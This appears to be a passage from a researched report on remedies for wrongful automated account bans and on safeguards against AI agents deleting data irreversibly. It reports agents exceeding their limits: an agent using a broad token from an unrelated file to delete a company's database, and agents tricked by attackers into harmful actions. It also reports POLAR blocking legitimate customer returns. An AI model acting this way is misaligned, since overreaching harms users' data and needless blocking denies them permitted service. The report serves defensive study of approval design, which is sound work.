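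This only works if the second system makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of innocent users. If its errors are unrelated to the first system's, it will confirm only one wrongful ban in 20. If both systems learned from the same examples, it might confirm most of them, even though its overall error rate is still 5%. According to heise online, Meta's models learned partly from past human decisions on appeals. They may therefore also have learned the reviewers' mistakes.

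Critics can reply that a lower average error rate does not help a person who is wrongly banned. For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company's error rate stayed steady in late 2025, except that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Users affected by the bug needed Meta to correct their individual cases.

The reply is sound, but it applies to human reviewers as well, because a user is no better off being turned down by a tired moderator than by software. It is therefore more an argument for correcting individual cases reliably than for human review in particular. A platform could let a second AI reopen accounts by itself and send any case where it would uphold the ban to a person. That would clear many innocent users quickly and leave staff more time for the rest, though some abusers would get their accounts back by mistake.

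Meta says that people already make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement", a stronger claim than its earlier statement that they play a "key role". But users say their appeals were refused within minutes, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim unless the reviewers spent very little time on them.

### Approving an agent's actions

People who use AI agents face the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

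A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). An outside company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is strong evidence that repeated prompts weaken attention.

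Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. The classifier also did slightly worse on real cases. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In both posts, the company advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

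Fatigue can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

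Reducing the number of prompts does not by itself make people catch more of the machine's mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. Most people had set their rules to "ask", and participants themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

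In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action did about as well as the automated reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers did far worse than the classifier. This may be because Yan's participants encountered danger more often. They had something to refuse in more than a third of cases, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many safe ones, which is much closer to real work.

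### When human review helps

Reviewers need to see the evidence that separates a mistake from a justified decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send a file called report.csv, which looked harmless but contained the raw invoices, a problem that only the earlier steps revealed.

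| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

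Reviewers who saw more evidence approved far fewer unsafe actions but refused a few more legitimate ones. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Reviewers need time to use the evidence. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) looked at 27 appeals in online retail and found that the successful ones needed more investigation and evidence than the others. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a hurried reviewer will tend to uphold the original decision. Growing workloads may have a similar effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that at one company where AI was writing more of the code, the share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without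 comment stayed near 50%.

Reviewers also need to reach their own view. Green cites experiments in which people made better decisions if they gave a preliminary answer before seeing the software's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends asking reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the software. Asking in both cases matters because people avoid extra work. Participants in a study by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. A moderator who must write a report to reopen an account, but can uphold a ban with one click, has a similar reason to uphold the ban.

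None of this helps if the reviewer's decision has no effect, as happened at Discord. Reviewers therefore need a working way to reopen an account, and the company should check that it reopened.

Finally, reviewers need to learn about their mistakes. A moderator who wrongly upholds a ban usually never hears about it, because the user has no further appeal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the software. A platform could also plant known wrongful bans among the appeals, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its test, and then tell reviewers which ones they missed.

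## What can courts and liability law give back?

A court can order a company to reopen an account, hand over data or pay for a loss. Unlike an out-of-court dispute body, it can enforce its decision. Reported cases end more often with a reopened account than with money, because claimants have to prove what the loss was worth and companies' terms limit what they will pay.

### German orders to reopen accounts

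The German case law builds on two rulings of 29 July 2021 by the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. Facebook had deleted posts hostile to migrants and temporarily blocked the users who wrote them. The court accepted that Facebook could set rules stricter than the criminal law, but only if its terms committed it to a fair procedure. According to *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* (Etteldorf, 2021), Facebook had to tell users about a deleted post at least afterwards and about a planned block beforehand. It also had to give its reason, let them respond and decide again. Its terms included none of this, so the clause that allowed deletions and blocks was invalid, and users blocked under it could demand their accounts back.

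The remedy comes from ordinary contract law. A company that blocks a user without a valid clause allowing it breaks their contract. Under German law, whoever causes damage must first put things back as they were, and owes money only where that is impossible or not enough. An order to reopen the account is therefore a form of compensation.

Munich's higher regional court applied these rules in March 2026 to a social media account that the platform had closed on 30 September 2022. In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (OLG München, 2026), the court treated the permanent closure as a termination of the contract without notice, so the platform had to prove it had a serious reason. The platform had since deleted the post behind the ban, so nobody could check whether the post broke a rule. The court held this against the platform and ordered it to restore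 the account in full.

Meta also argued that the user had broken its terms by opening a second account after the ban. The court rejected this because he was only reacting to an unlawful closure. That reasoning could help other users whom Meta accuses of evading a ban, but only if the first ban was unlawful.

The user may still get back less than the order suggests. The judges noted that the platform had deleted his stored data after closing the account, but did not explain how the platform was supposed to recover it. They also refused to order the platform to reconnect him with his former contacts because he had not listed them, though he could have first demanded the list from the platform.

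The 2021 rulings also help newer users less. The Munich user had never agreed to his platform's revised terms of July 2022, so the old, invalid clause still governed his case. Meta's current terms do provide for reasons and a chance to respond, as Nuremberg's higher regional court (OLG Nürnberg) noted in *Internationale Zuständigkeit bei Beschwerde gegen Sperrung eines Facebook-Accounts* (2025). Users who have accepted such terms will usually have to show that the company broke its own procedure or had no good reason for the ban.

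### Interim orders for people who earn a living online

The Munich user waited almost three and a half years. A claimant who can't wait that long can ask for an interim injunction, a temporary court order issued before a full trial.

One video creator said he earned €90,000 a month from three channels, which paid his living costs and his staff. His platform had closed some of his other channels in November 2024 for spam and deception. It closed these three in January 2025, saying that his continued use of them evaded the earlier bans. In *Freischaltung von Social-Media-Kanälen im Eilverfahren* (2025), the OLG Bamberg disagreed, because an ordinary reader could take "evading" to mean repeating the forbidden conduct elsewhere, and the platform did not claim that the content of the three channels broke any rule.

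The creator lost in the lower court, but about six months after the closures the Bamberg judges ordered the platform to reopen the channels until 31 January 2027. They expected that he could get a trial decision by then. They found the case urgent because he was losing followers and could not recover his lost income from those months even if he later won. A hobbyist with no such income would find it much harder to show urgency.

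Meta closed another influencer's Instagram account, which had almost a million followers, on 28 April 2026 without identifying a post as the reason. It reopened the account on 4 June and closed it again within seconds, this time citing intellectual property. On 14 July, 11 weeks after the first ban, Frankfurt's higher regional court ordered Meta to stop blocking the account, according to LHR's *OLG Frankfurt*, a report by the law firm that represented her. Meta had not responded to her appeal, so the judges did not hear its side, and it can still object in the lower court.

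The Nuremberg claimant, an influencer with 167,000 followers, lost a similar case in August 2025. Meta had accused her of breaking its rules on human exploitation, but she said she mainly posted pictures of herself in different outfits. The judges held that German courts had no jurisdiction, so they never decided whether the ban was justified.

Under EU rules, consumers can sue a foreign company in their own country, but people who use an account for business generally cannot rely on this rule. The Nuremberg court treated the influencer's complaint as a contract dispute, which she could not bring in Germany against Meta's Irish company. The Frankfurt court instead treated an unexplained ban as an abuse of market power, since she depended on Instagram to reach her followers. That made the ban a wrongful act with effects in Germany, so a German court could hear the case even though she lived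 in Cyprus.

Düsseldorf's higher regional court had taken a similar view in April 2025, in a non-profit film workshop's case against Meta, according to another law firm, Heuking (2025). But the Nuremberg judges could cite two 2025 decisions from a different panel of the Frankfurt court that supported their position. A business user's chances may therefore depend on which judges get the case.

Suing can help even a claimant who loses. Meta reopened the Nuremberg influencer's account while her appeal was pending, but she then reported four new blocks within three days and had to pay the costs of the appeal.

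### Getting the data without the account

Someone who mainly wants their photos may not need the account back. Article 15 of the GDPR gives them a right to a copy of their data, and Article 20 adds a right to portability, which entitles them to the data they supplied, such as posts and pictures, in a format that other software can read. Article 20 applies when a company processes the data automatically under a contract or with the user's consent, which should cover most of what people keep in an online account.

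Users keep their rights of access and portability after the company closes their account, but neither right brings back a username, followers or purchased games. A request is normally free, and the company has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. Access covers more than portability because it can include the company's conclusions about the user, such as a label marking them as a suspected fraudster.

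The company may withhold material that would harm other people's rights, and it cannot be expected to send out illegal images. But it would need a specific legal ground to withhold a banned user's harmless files as well, and an accusation of breaking the rules is not enough by itself.

These rights don't help once the company has erased the data, so a banned user should send the request immediately rather than wait for the result of an appeal. The user can also invoke Article 18, which lets people ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. This is the closest the GDPR comes to a freeze on deletion, but the user has to know about it and ask before the data is erased.

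If the company does not answer, the user can complain to a regulator or sue. The GDPR lets people bring such a suit where they live, even if they are not consumers. An influencer who cannot sue at home over the ban may therefore still be able to sue there for her data. A lawsuit can also lead a platform to disclose more. In the Munich case, the platform gave the user some of the information he wanted about his posts and the reasons for its actions only after he sued.

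### What is a photo or a follower worth?

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial and emotional harm. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that the claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, actual damage and a causal link between the two. The damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

A user suing under the GDPR over a wrongful ban would have to identify a breach, such as an unlawful automated decision, an ignored request for access or a failure to protect data against accidental loss, because the ban itself is not automatically one. Awards can also be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for the mere loss of control over data that strangers had collected from Facebook. Someone who has lost the only pictures of a dead relative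 could argue for much more, but the court gave no figure for such a loss.

Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaching its duties under that law. A platform might breach them by giving no reasons for a ban or by leaving an appeal entirely to software. The user still has to show that the breach caused the loss. If the platform would have closed the account after a proper review, a defective notice may have caused no loss. It is also unsettled whether courts can order a platform to reopen an account under Article 54. The Bamberg court mentioned a legal commentary that supports this, but did not need to decide the question.

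Lost business is the easiest loss to value, if the claimant has good records. Suppose a shop sells €10,000 of goods a month through Instagram and spends €7,000 on stock and postage. If it is banned for two months, it loses the €6,000 profit it would have made on €20,000 of sales, or less if some customers order by email instead. At the €90,000 a month that the Bamberg creator reported, six months would come to €540,000 before any deductions for expenses or for sales made another way.

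The value of followers lies mostly in future sales or advertising, so a claimant who asks for both lost profits and the value of the followers may be counting the same money twice. Followers also have no separate market price that a court could look up.

Lost family photos are even harder to compensate, because their value is almost entirely emotional. German courts generally award money for emotional harm only where a statute provides for it. Article 82 of the GDPR does, so a claim under it is more useful here than one for breach of contract.

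### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help some people who lose data to an AI agent. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the damage it causes, even if nobody can prove carelessness. That damage can include destroyed or corrupted data, provided the victim did not use the data for professional purposes.

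Suppose a parent in Lyon starts using a new AI agent in 2027 and asks it to tidy a laptop, but it deletes 15 years of family photos. The parent has to prove that the agent was defective, that the data is gone and that the defect caused the loss. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as test results, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

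The manufacturer would probably reply that the parent had given the agent full access. This could reduce the award if the parent was careless, but would not necessarily defeat the claim. OpenAI has said that its agent should not delete users' files by mistake even with full access, and a claimant could use a statement like that to show what people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer's terms could not exclude or limit this liability.

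The parent might still receive little. If a backup restores the photos free of charge, there is normally no financial loss to compensate. If a specialist recovers them for €800, that cost is a clear loss. But if the photos are gone for good, most of the harm is emotional, and under the directive each country's law determines whether that harm is compensated, so the claim may be most uncertain when the loss is worst.

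A European company in PocketOS's position would have no claim under the directive, because only human beings can claim and because its booking records would count as professional data. A self-employed person who lost such records, or a professor who lost lecture notes, would fail on the second ground alone. The exclusion applies even if the data was also used privately, so the directive would not cover a family's address book that also serves a small business.

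PocketOS would instead have to rely on its contracts with the hosting company and the agent's maker, or prove that one of them was negligent. The directive also does not cover people who lost files to models released earlier in 2026. It is unlikely to help most banned users either, because a company that withholds data has not destroyed it, and a deliberate decision to close an account is hard to describe as a product defect.

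### Why American claimants start further back

In the United States, a banned user who sues a platform must first overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have often applied it to removed posts and closed accounts, reasoning that deciding what to carry is part of publishing. A separate provision protects platforms that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable.

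Claims over a broken promise have a better chance. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed users who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements to sue Meta for breach of contract, although Section 230 blocked their other claims. Meta has appealed, and the case is back before the same court. Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), filed by six organisations, supports the users.

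A banned user who sues for breach of contract has to identify a promise that the platform broke, and the terms contain few. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination* lists clauses on closing accounts at 270 of 343 platforms. According to its automated summary, Meta's terms let the company disable accounts at its discretion.

The terms also restrict what a successful claimant can recover. ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap* reproduces Meta's clause from an August 2026 copy. The clause excludes lost profits, revenue and data, and caps other damages at US$100 or the amount the user paid Meta in the past 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $14.99 a month for Meta Verified for a year could recover at most $179.88. The clause applies only as far as the law permits, so a court may refuse to enforce it. Consumers in Europe have stronger protection against such terms.

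Many companies' terms also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court, and forbid class actions, in which users sue as a group. These terms make small claims not worth pursuing, because no lawyer will spend months on a $100 case. Meta's terms for commercial users ban class actions, according to ConductAtlas. Some arbitration clauses still allow users to sue in small claims court. The money transfer company Wise, for example, does not let either side force an individual small claim into arbitration.

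Section 230 would probably give less protection to the maker of an AI agent, because the agent's own command deletes the files and no other user's post is involved. Liability caps could still apply, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The rulings and settlements described here all concern accounts, so they don't show how a court would treat a deletion by an agent.

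### Small claims against Meta

Small claims courts are cheap, informal and designed for people without lawyers. Engadget's *How small claims court became Meta's customer service hotline* followed five people who had sued Meta in four states over about two years, up to 2024. Three of the five got at least one account back.

| Claimant | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Garza, massage business | Hackers took over her accounts | $7,268.65, after more than a year and three court appearances |
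| Ray Palena | A hacker ran scams from his account | Account back after eight months, at a cost of about $700 |
| Ryan, an estate agent | Ban over an alleged copyright violation | Account back |
| Ryan's partner | The same ban | Account permanently deleted; $3,500 settlement |
| Shaun Freeman | One account disabled, one inaccessible | Case dismissed because he did not serve the papers properly |
| Ron Gaul | Account disabled after harassment | Case dismissed after Meta moved it to a higher court |

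Palena received a link to reset his password less than half an hour before his hearing. A court date, like a call from a journalist, seems to bring a case to someone who can reopen the account. Garza won because Meta did not turn up, so her case is weak evidence of how a contested hearing would have ended. Meta had argued that its terms limited her to $100, but it missed the next hearing too, and the judge awarded her the full amount.

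Restoration came too late for Ryan's partner. The couple say they had already lost tens of thousands of dollars in potential sales, but an Arizona small claims court could award at most $3,500. They did not pursue the case further because no lawyer would take it on without $15,000 in advance.

Later claims have followed a similar course. CJ Milli, a Californian, wrote that Meta received her court papers on 12 November 2025 for a hearing in March, and that she had her account back by 3 January (Milli, 2026). Nobody has independently confirmed her story. Mark Zuckerberg, an American lawyer who shares his name with Meta's chief executive, sued Meta in 2025 after it repeatedly disabled his account on the grounds that he was impersonating a celebrity. He wanted the benefit of advertising he had paid for. Meta reopened the account and said it had disabled it by mistake, according to Fortune (2025).

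A claimant whose case stalls can wait much longer. Emmett Soldati sued in 2018 after his New Hampshire café's account disappeared from Instagram. The state's supreme court revived his claim in 2020, and New England Public Media (2024) reported his win more than five years after he filed.

A joint lawsuit could spread the legal costs among users. TechIssuesToday reported that Wesley Cornwell, a Minnesota lawyer, was gathering users affected by Meta's wave of bans for a possible class action, but Meta's terms may prevent one.

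### Time, cost and the likely result

An American with a straightforward case can expect a filing fee that is usually under $100, a wait of two months to a year, and a reasonable chance of regaining the account if its contents still exist. Compensation is less likely and rarely covers a business's full loss. Complaining to a state attorney general is cheaper, and Freeman once recovered an account that way. But 41 attorneys general told Meta in 2024 that they refused to act as its customer service.

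In Germany, a business user may get an interim order within two to six months, while an ordinary user may need several years. The loser generally pays both sides' lawyers and the court. The Munich judges valued the claim for the account at €10,000. Under the statutory fee scales, losing a claim of that size costs about €5,000 in the first court alone. The Munich user got his account back but still had to pay 64% of the costs because many of his other demands failed. He also could not recover the nearly €3,000 he said he had spent on lawyers before the case.

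These estimates are probably optimistic, because law firms publicise their victories and people who give up after one rejected appeal never appear in court records. For most private users in the EU, the sensible first step is to request their data, which is free, while the company still has it.

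## What should stand between an AI agent and a deletion that cannot be undone?

Courts can rarely make up for destroyed data, so most of the protection against an AI agent's mistakes has to be in place before the agent deletes anything. Software can keep a copy, ask for approval or refuse the command, but developers first need a way to tell which actions a user could reverse.

### Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

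Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort every action an agent can take into four classes. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, leaves the outside world unchanged. A reversible action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse (deleting that file). A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can produce an acceptable result at some cost, as when an agent cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, has no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one.

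The word "idempotent" is an unfortunate choice because programmers normally use it for an action that has the same effect whether done once or twice, and deleting a database fits that description. The paper's formula has this meaning too, so anyone applying the classes should rely on its wording rather than the formula, since the wording requires that the action change nothing.

Zhai and colleagues mainly studied users who change their minds while an agent is working. Their method finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new request, undoes the work from there and keeps everything before it. In simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks, it scored about as well as starting again (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5) and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run instead of 11.41.

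No such method can help once an agent has deleted unique data, however good the model is. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the only solution is to change the tools so that actions are reversible by default and irreversible steps come late in the task.

They also define a reversibility ratio for each task:

reversibility ratio = number of tools that are idempotent or reversible ÷ number of tools available

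The share of an agent's tools that do nothing irreversible is a poor measure of safety because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how much damage each can do. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, of which 19 read files or make reversible changes and one permanently deletes databases. Adding a soft delete to that last tool would raise the share only from 0.95 to 1, but it would remove nearly all the danger.

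### Five levels, each with a default rule

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels and suggest how much freedom an agent should have at each.

| Level | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
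| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone |

An action counts as R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The deletion of PocketOS's database failed the second condition because only Railway's staff could reach a recent copy. In hindsight the deletion was R3, but anyone who believed Railway's statement that such deletions were permanent would have called it R4.

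The right level depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsent text and then reopened them. Plain text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A single label for "close tab" would be wrong for some users. In another test, they used the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, the version history tool. This restored the files but not Git's record of a merge that had been in progress. Having an undo command therefore doesn't qualify an action as R1 until someone has tested what the command restores.

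### How well have the five levels been tested?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools at R0 and 115 at R4. Developers can already mark an MCP tool as read-only or destructive, so a simpler system could rely on those marks. When converted to the five levels, the marks differed from the new labels for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. A system using the marks would have let an agent use 20 tools without the approval that the new labels required, and would have required approval for 41 tools that did not need it under the new labels.

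These differences do not show which label is right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with the help of AI. Only Sufi reviewed a sample, approving most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Without independent raters, it is unclear whether two organisations would give the same tool the same level.

The pair also replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when different rules would have required approval. In 29 of the runs, they could identify the harmful action that an attacker had tricked the model into taking. A simple rule requiring approval before any change to data would have caught 18 of these. Their guard, which also tracks what the agent has read, would have caught all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than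 the simple rule.

The guard reviewed runs that were already over, so it did not stop anything. All 11 of its extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated such visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same number as the simple rule. Because its advantage was in spotting possible leaks, the test provides little evidence about whether the five levels would prevent mistaken deletions.

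### Blocking everything without a way back

A stricter system could refuse any action it has no known way to undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built one, *POLAR*, by writing out how each tool's effects could be reversed. Before an agent makes a change, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a refund with a fee scores less, and a step with no remedy scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. For example, it blocks an action whose undo steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.6.

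Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the average task-completion score by 0.11 to 0.18 points for four of the models. But it improved the score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, and stronger models often did worse with it. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request, were among the actions POLAR blocked most often there.

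The search for undo steps may not have caused the gains. In a separate airline test, the full system raised one model's score by 0.080, while a version with almost no undo steps available, which therefore blocked nearly every change, raised it by 0.087. Weak agents may do better when they are allowed to do less. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR's results are better evidence of how much a blanket ban on irreversible actions would reduce task completion than of how much harm it would prevent.

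### Six safeguards and the failures they answer

Classifying actions does not protect any data by itself. The user still needs safeguards, and each one deals with a different kind of failure.

A narrow access token limits what an agent can delete by mistake. It should cover only one project and the few commands the task requires, and expire when the task is finished. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues for short-lived, tightly limited tokens because anyone who finds a long-lasting key can use it. NIST also warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more. Something similar happened at PocketOS, where the agent used a broad token from an unrelated file. Companies therefore need to remove old keys from their files as well as issue better ones.

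A snapshot, a copy made just before the action, helps when an agent has the right access but uses it badly. The software should confirm that the copy exists before it runs the command, and keep the copy where the agent cannot delete it. Restoring a snapshot can also destroy data. If an agent damages a report at nine o'clock and a colleague adds a page at ten, restoring the earlier copy at eleven deletes the new page. Waghmare and Sufi found that later work was lost every time they restored a whole file that someone had edited after the agent. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved the later work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If the edits were on the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to fix.

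A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. It can catch an agent that has chosen the wrong target, such as the real home folder instead of a temporary one. Repeating the command would tell the user very little, so the preview must follow links and list the actual locations and number of files. In the reported loss of 48,218 project files, a preview listing thousands of files outside the test copy would have given the developer a reason to stop. Software could also stop automatically above a set number of files. If the deletion goes ahead, the service should delete only the files on the list, in case the folder has changed since the preview.

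Soft delete keeps deleted data recoverable for a period, so people can undo mistakes they notice only afterwards. It has to work in every interface that can delete data, including the API, which Railway originally left out. The agent must also not be able to shorten the recovery period.

Backups protect against a failure of the service or its soft delete, but only if the credentials that can delete the original cannot be used to access the backups. That separation saved William Baude's law notes. A small firm can keep a copy with another provider, under an account that its agents never use. The firm should also practise restoring the copy, because backups can fail, as TV4's did.

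Some deletions will remain irreversible even with these safeguards, such as erasing the last backup of a retired system. These need a second approver besides the person who gave the agent the task. The approver should see the result of the dry run and answer through a channel the agent cannot use, such as their own phone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, recommends that several agents agree before a person approves a high-stakes action. But agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so the person should not rely much on their agreement.

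### When is it worth delaying a deletion?

Suppose a firm's agent wants to delete a database that it believes nobody uses. The firm could erase the data at once or hold it for 30 days first. Let *p* be the chance that the deletion is a mistake, *L* the loss if the data is gone for good, and *r* the chance that someone notices the mistake in time. The firm should hold the data if

*p* × *L* × *r* > cost of holding

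If *p* is 0.5%, *L* is $200,000 and *r* is 90%, holding the data is worth $900 on average. If storage costs $4, the firm should hold it.

The firm will rarely know *p* exactly, but it does not need to. With the other figures unchanged, holding is worthwhile unless the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 45,000 such deletions. A family does not need an exact value for its photos either. At the error rate used earlier, anyone who would pay more than about $900 to avoid losing them should accept the $4 cost.

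A longer hold gives people more time to notice a mistake. If they notice half of mistakes within two days and 90% within 30, a two-day hold is worth $500. Extending it to 30 days adds another $400 of value and costs less than $4. But if the agent is about to delete test files that someone could recreate for $5, a 30-day hold is worth about two cents. The agent should delete those files immediately if storing them would cost more than that.

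The result also depends on whose loss counts. Suppose the firm keeps its database with a hosting company whose terms limit compensation to $100. The hold is then worth 45 cents to the host, less than the $4 it costs, but $900 to the firm. A host that considers only its own liability will therefore erase data too soon. This is a strong argument for making a recovery period compulsory, or at least the default, with customers paying for the storage if necessary.

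An approval prompt would be worth much less than the hold in this example. If the firm's staff refused dangerous commands as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's experiment (13.6%), a prompt would be worth $136 on its own. It would add only about $14 to the value of the hold, because it would matter only for the one mistake in ten that nobody notices during the 30 days.

### Messages, erasure requests and slow approvals

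Recovery periods do not work for everything an agent does. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, and a settled payment may be impossible to get back. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders at R4, even if the sender can later delete it. The delay then has to come before the action. Software can keep an email in a queue for ten minutes or schedule a payment for the next morning. The same formula applies, except that the drawback is now the wait. A queue helps only if someone checks it, and some payments are too urgent to wait. For those, a spending limit and a list of approved recipients can reduce the possible loss.

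Privacy law is a more serious objection to keeping deleted data. Where a person has a right to erasure, Article 17 of the GDPR requires the company to erase their data "without undue delay". Hiding the data at once and keeping it for a few days in case of a mistake should usually be compatible with that, but a hold of a year would be hard to defend. The company can also justify a shorter hold for these requests than for an agent's own clean-up, since a person has deliberately asked for the deletion, though it might still erase the wrong customer's records. When the hold ends, the company has to erase its snapshots as well, or it will still have the data it was supposed to delete.

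Approvals also slow down work. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousand and reports that human approval is not always the recommended safeguard. In the replayed runs, the guard would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 agents each doing 20 tasks a day would face about 31,500 requests daily. Answering them at 30 seconds each would take 33 people a full eight-hour day, and people who answer requests all day are likely to stop reading them.

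The objection is a good reason to require approval only for actions that the other safeguards cannot make recoverable, but it is less certain how many approval requests this would avoid. When Waghmare and Sufi let snapshots replace approvals in their replay, requests in harmless runs fell from 1,904 to 1,903. They used snapshots only for text added to private files. Wider use might avoid more requests, but they did not test it.

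### Official guidance in 2026

No standards body appears to have set how long an agent's deletions must remain recoverable. The closest official text is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA and other agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, announced on 30 April (NSA, 2026). It advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions in advance, including the deletion of critical records, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is needed.

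The guidance also recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. A person should review requests to delete logs before they are carried out, which would help preserve evidence of what an agent did. Until better standards exist, the agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

This advice is sound, but it leaves out several details that decide whether someone gets their data back. The agencies do not define levels of reversibility, set a recovery period or require backups under separate credentials. They recommend a way to roll back an agent's behaviour to an earlier version, but that would not restore a file the agent had deleted. The guidance is also not binding, and the agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, not for people using agents on their home computers.

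The American work on standards is at an earlier stage. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists it as still under deliberation. Earlier that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing standards could establish an agent's identity and permissions, with public comments open until 2 April. By 27 October, the project had published the second post in a series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

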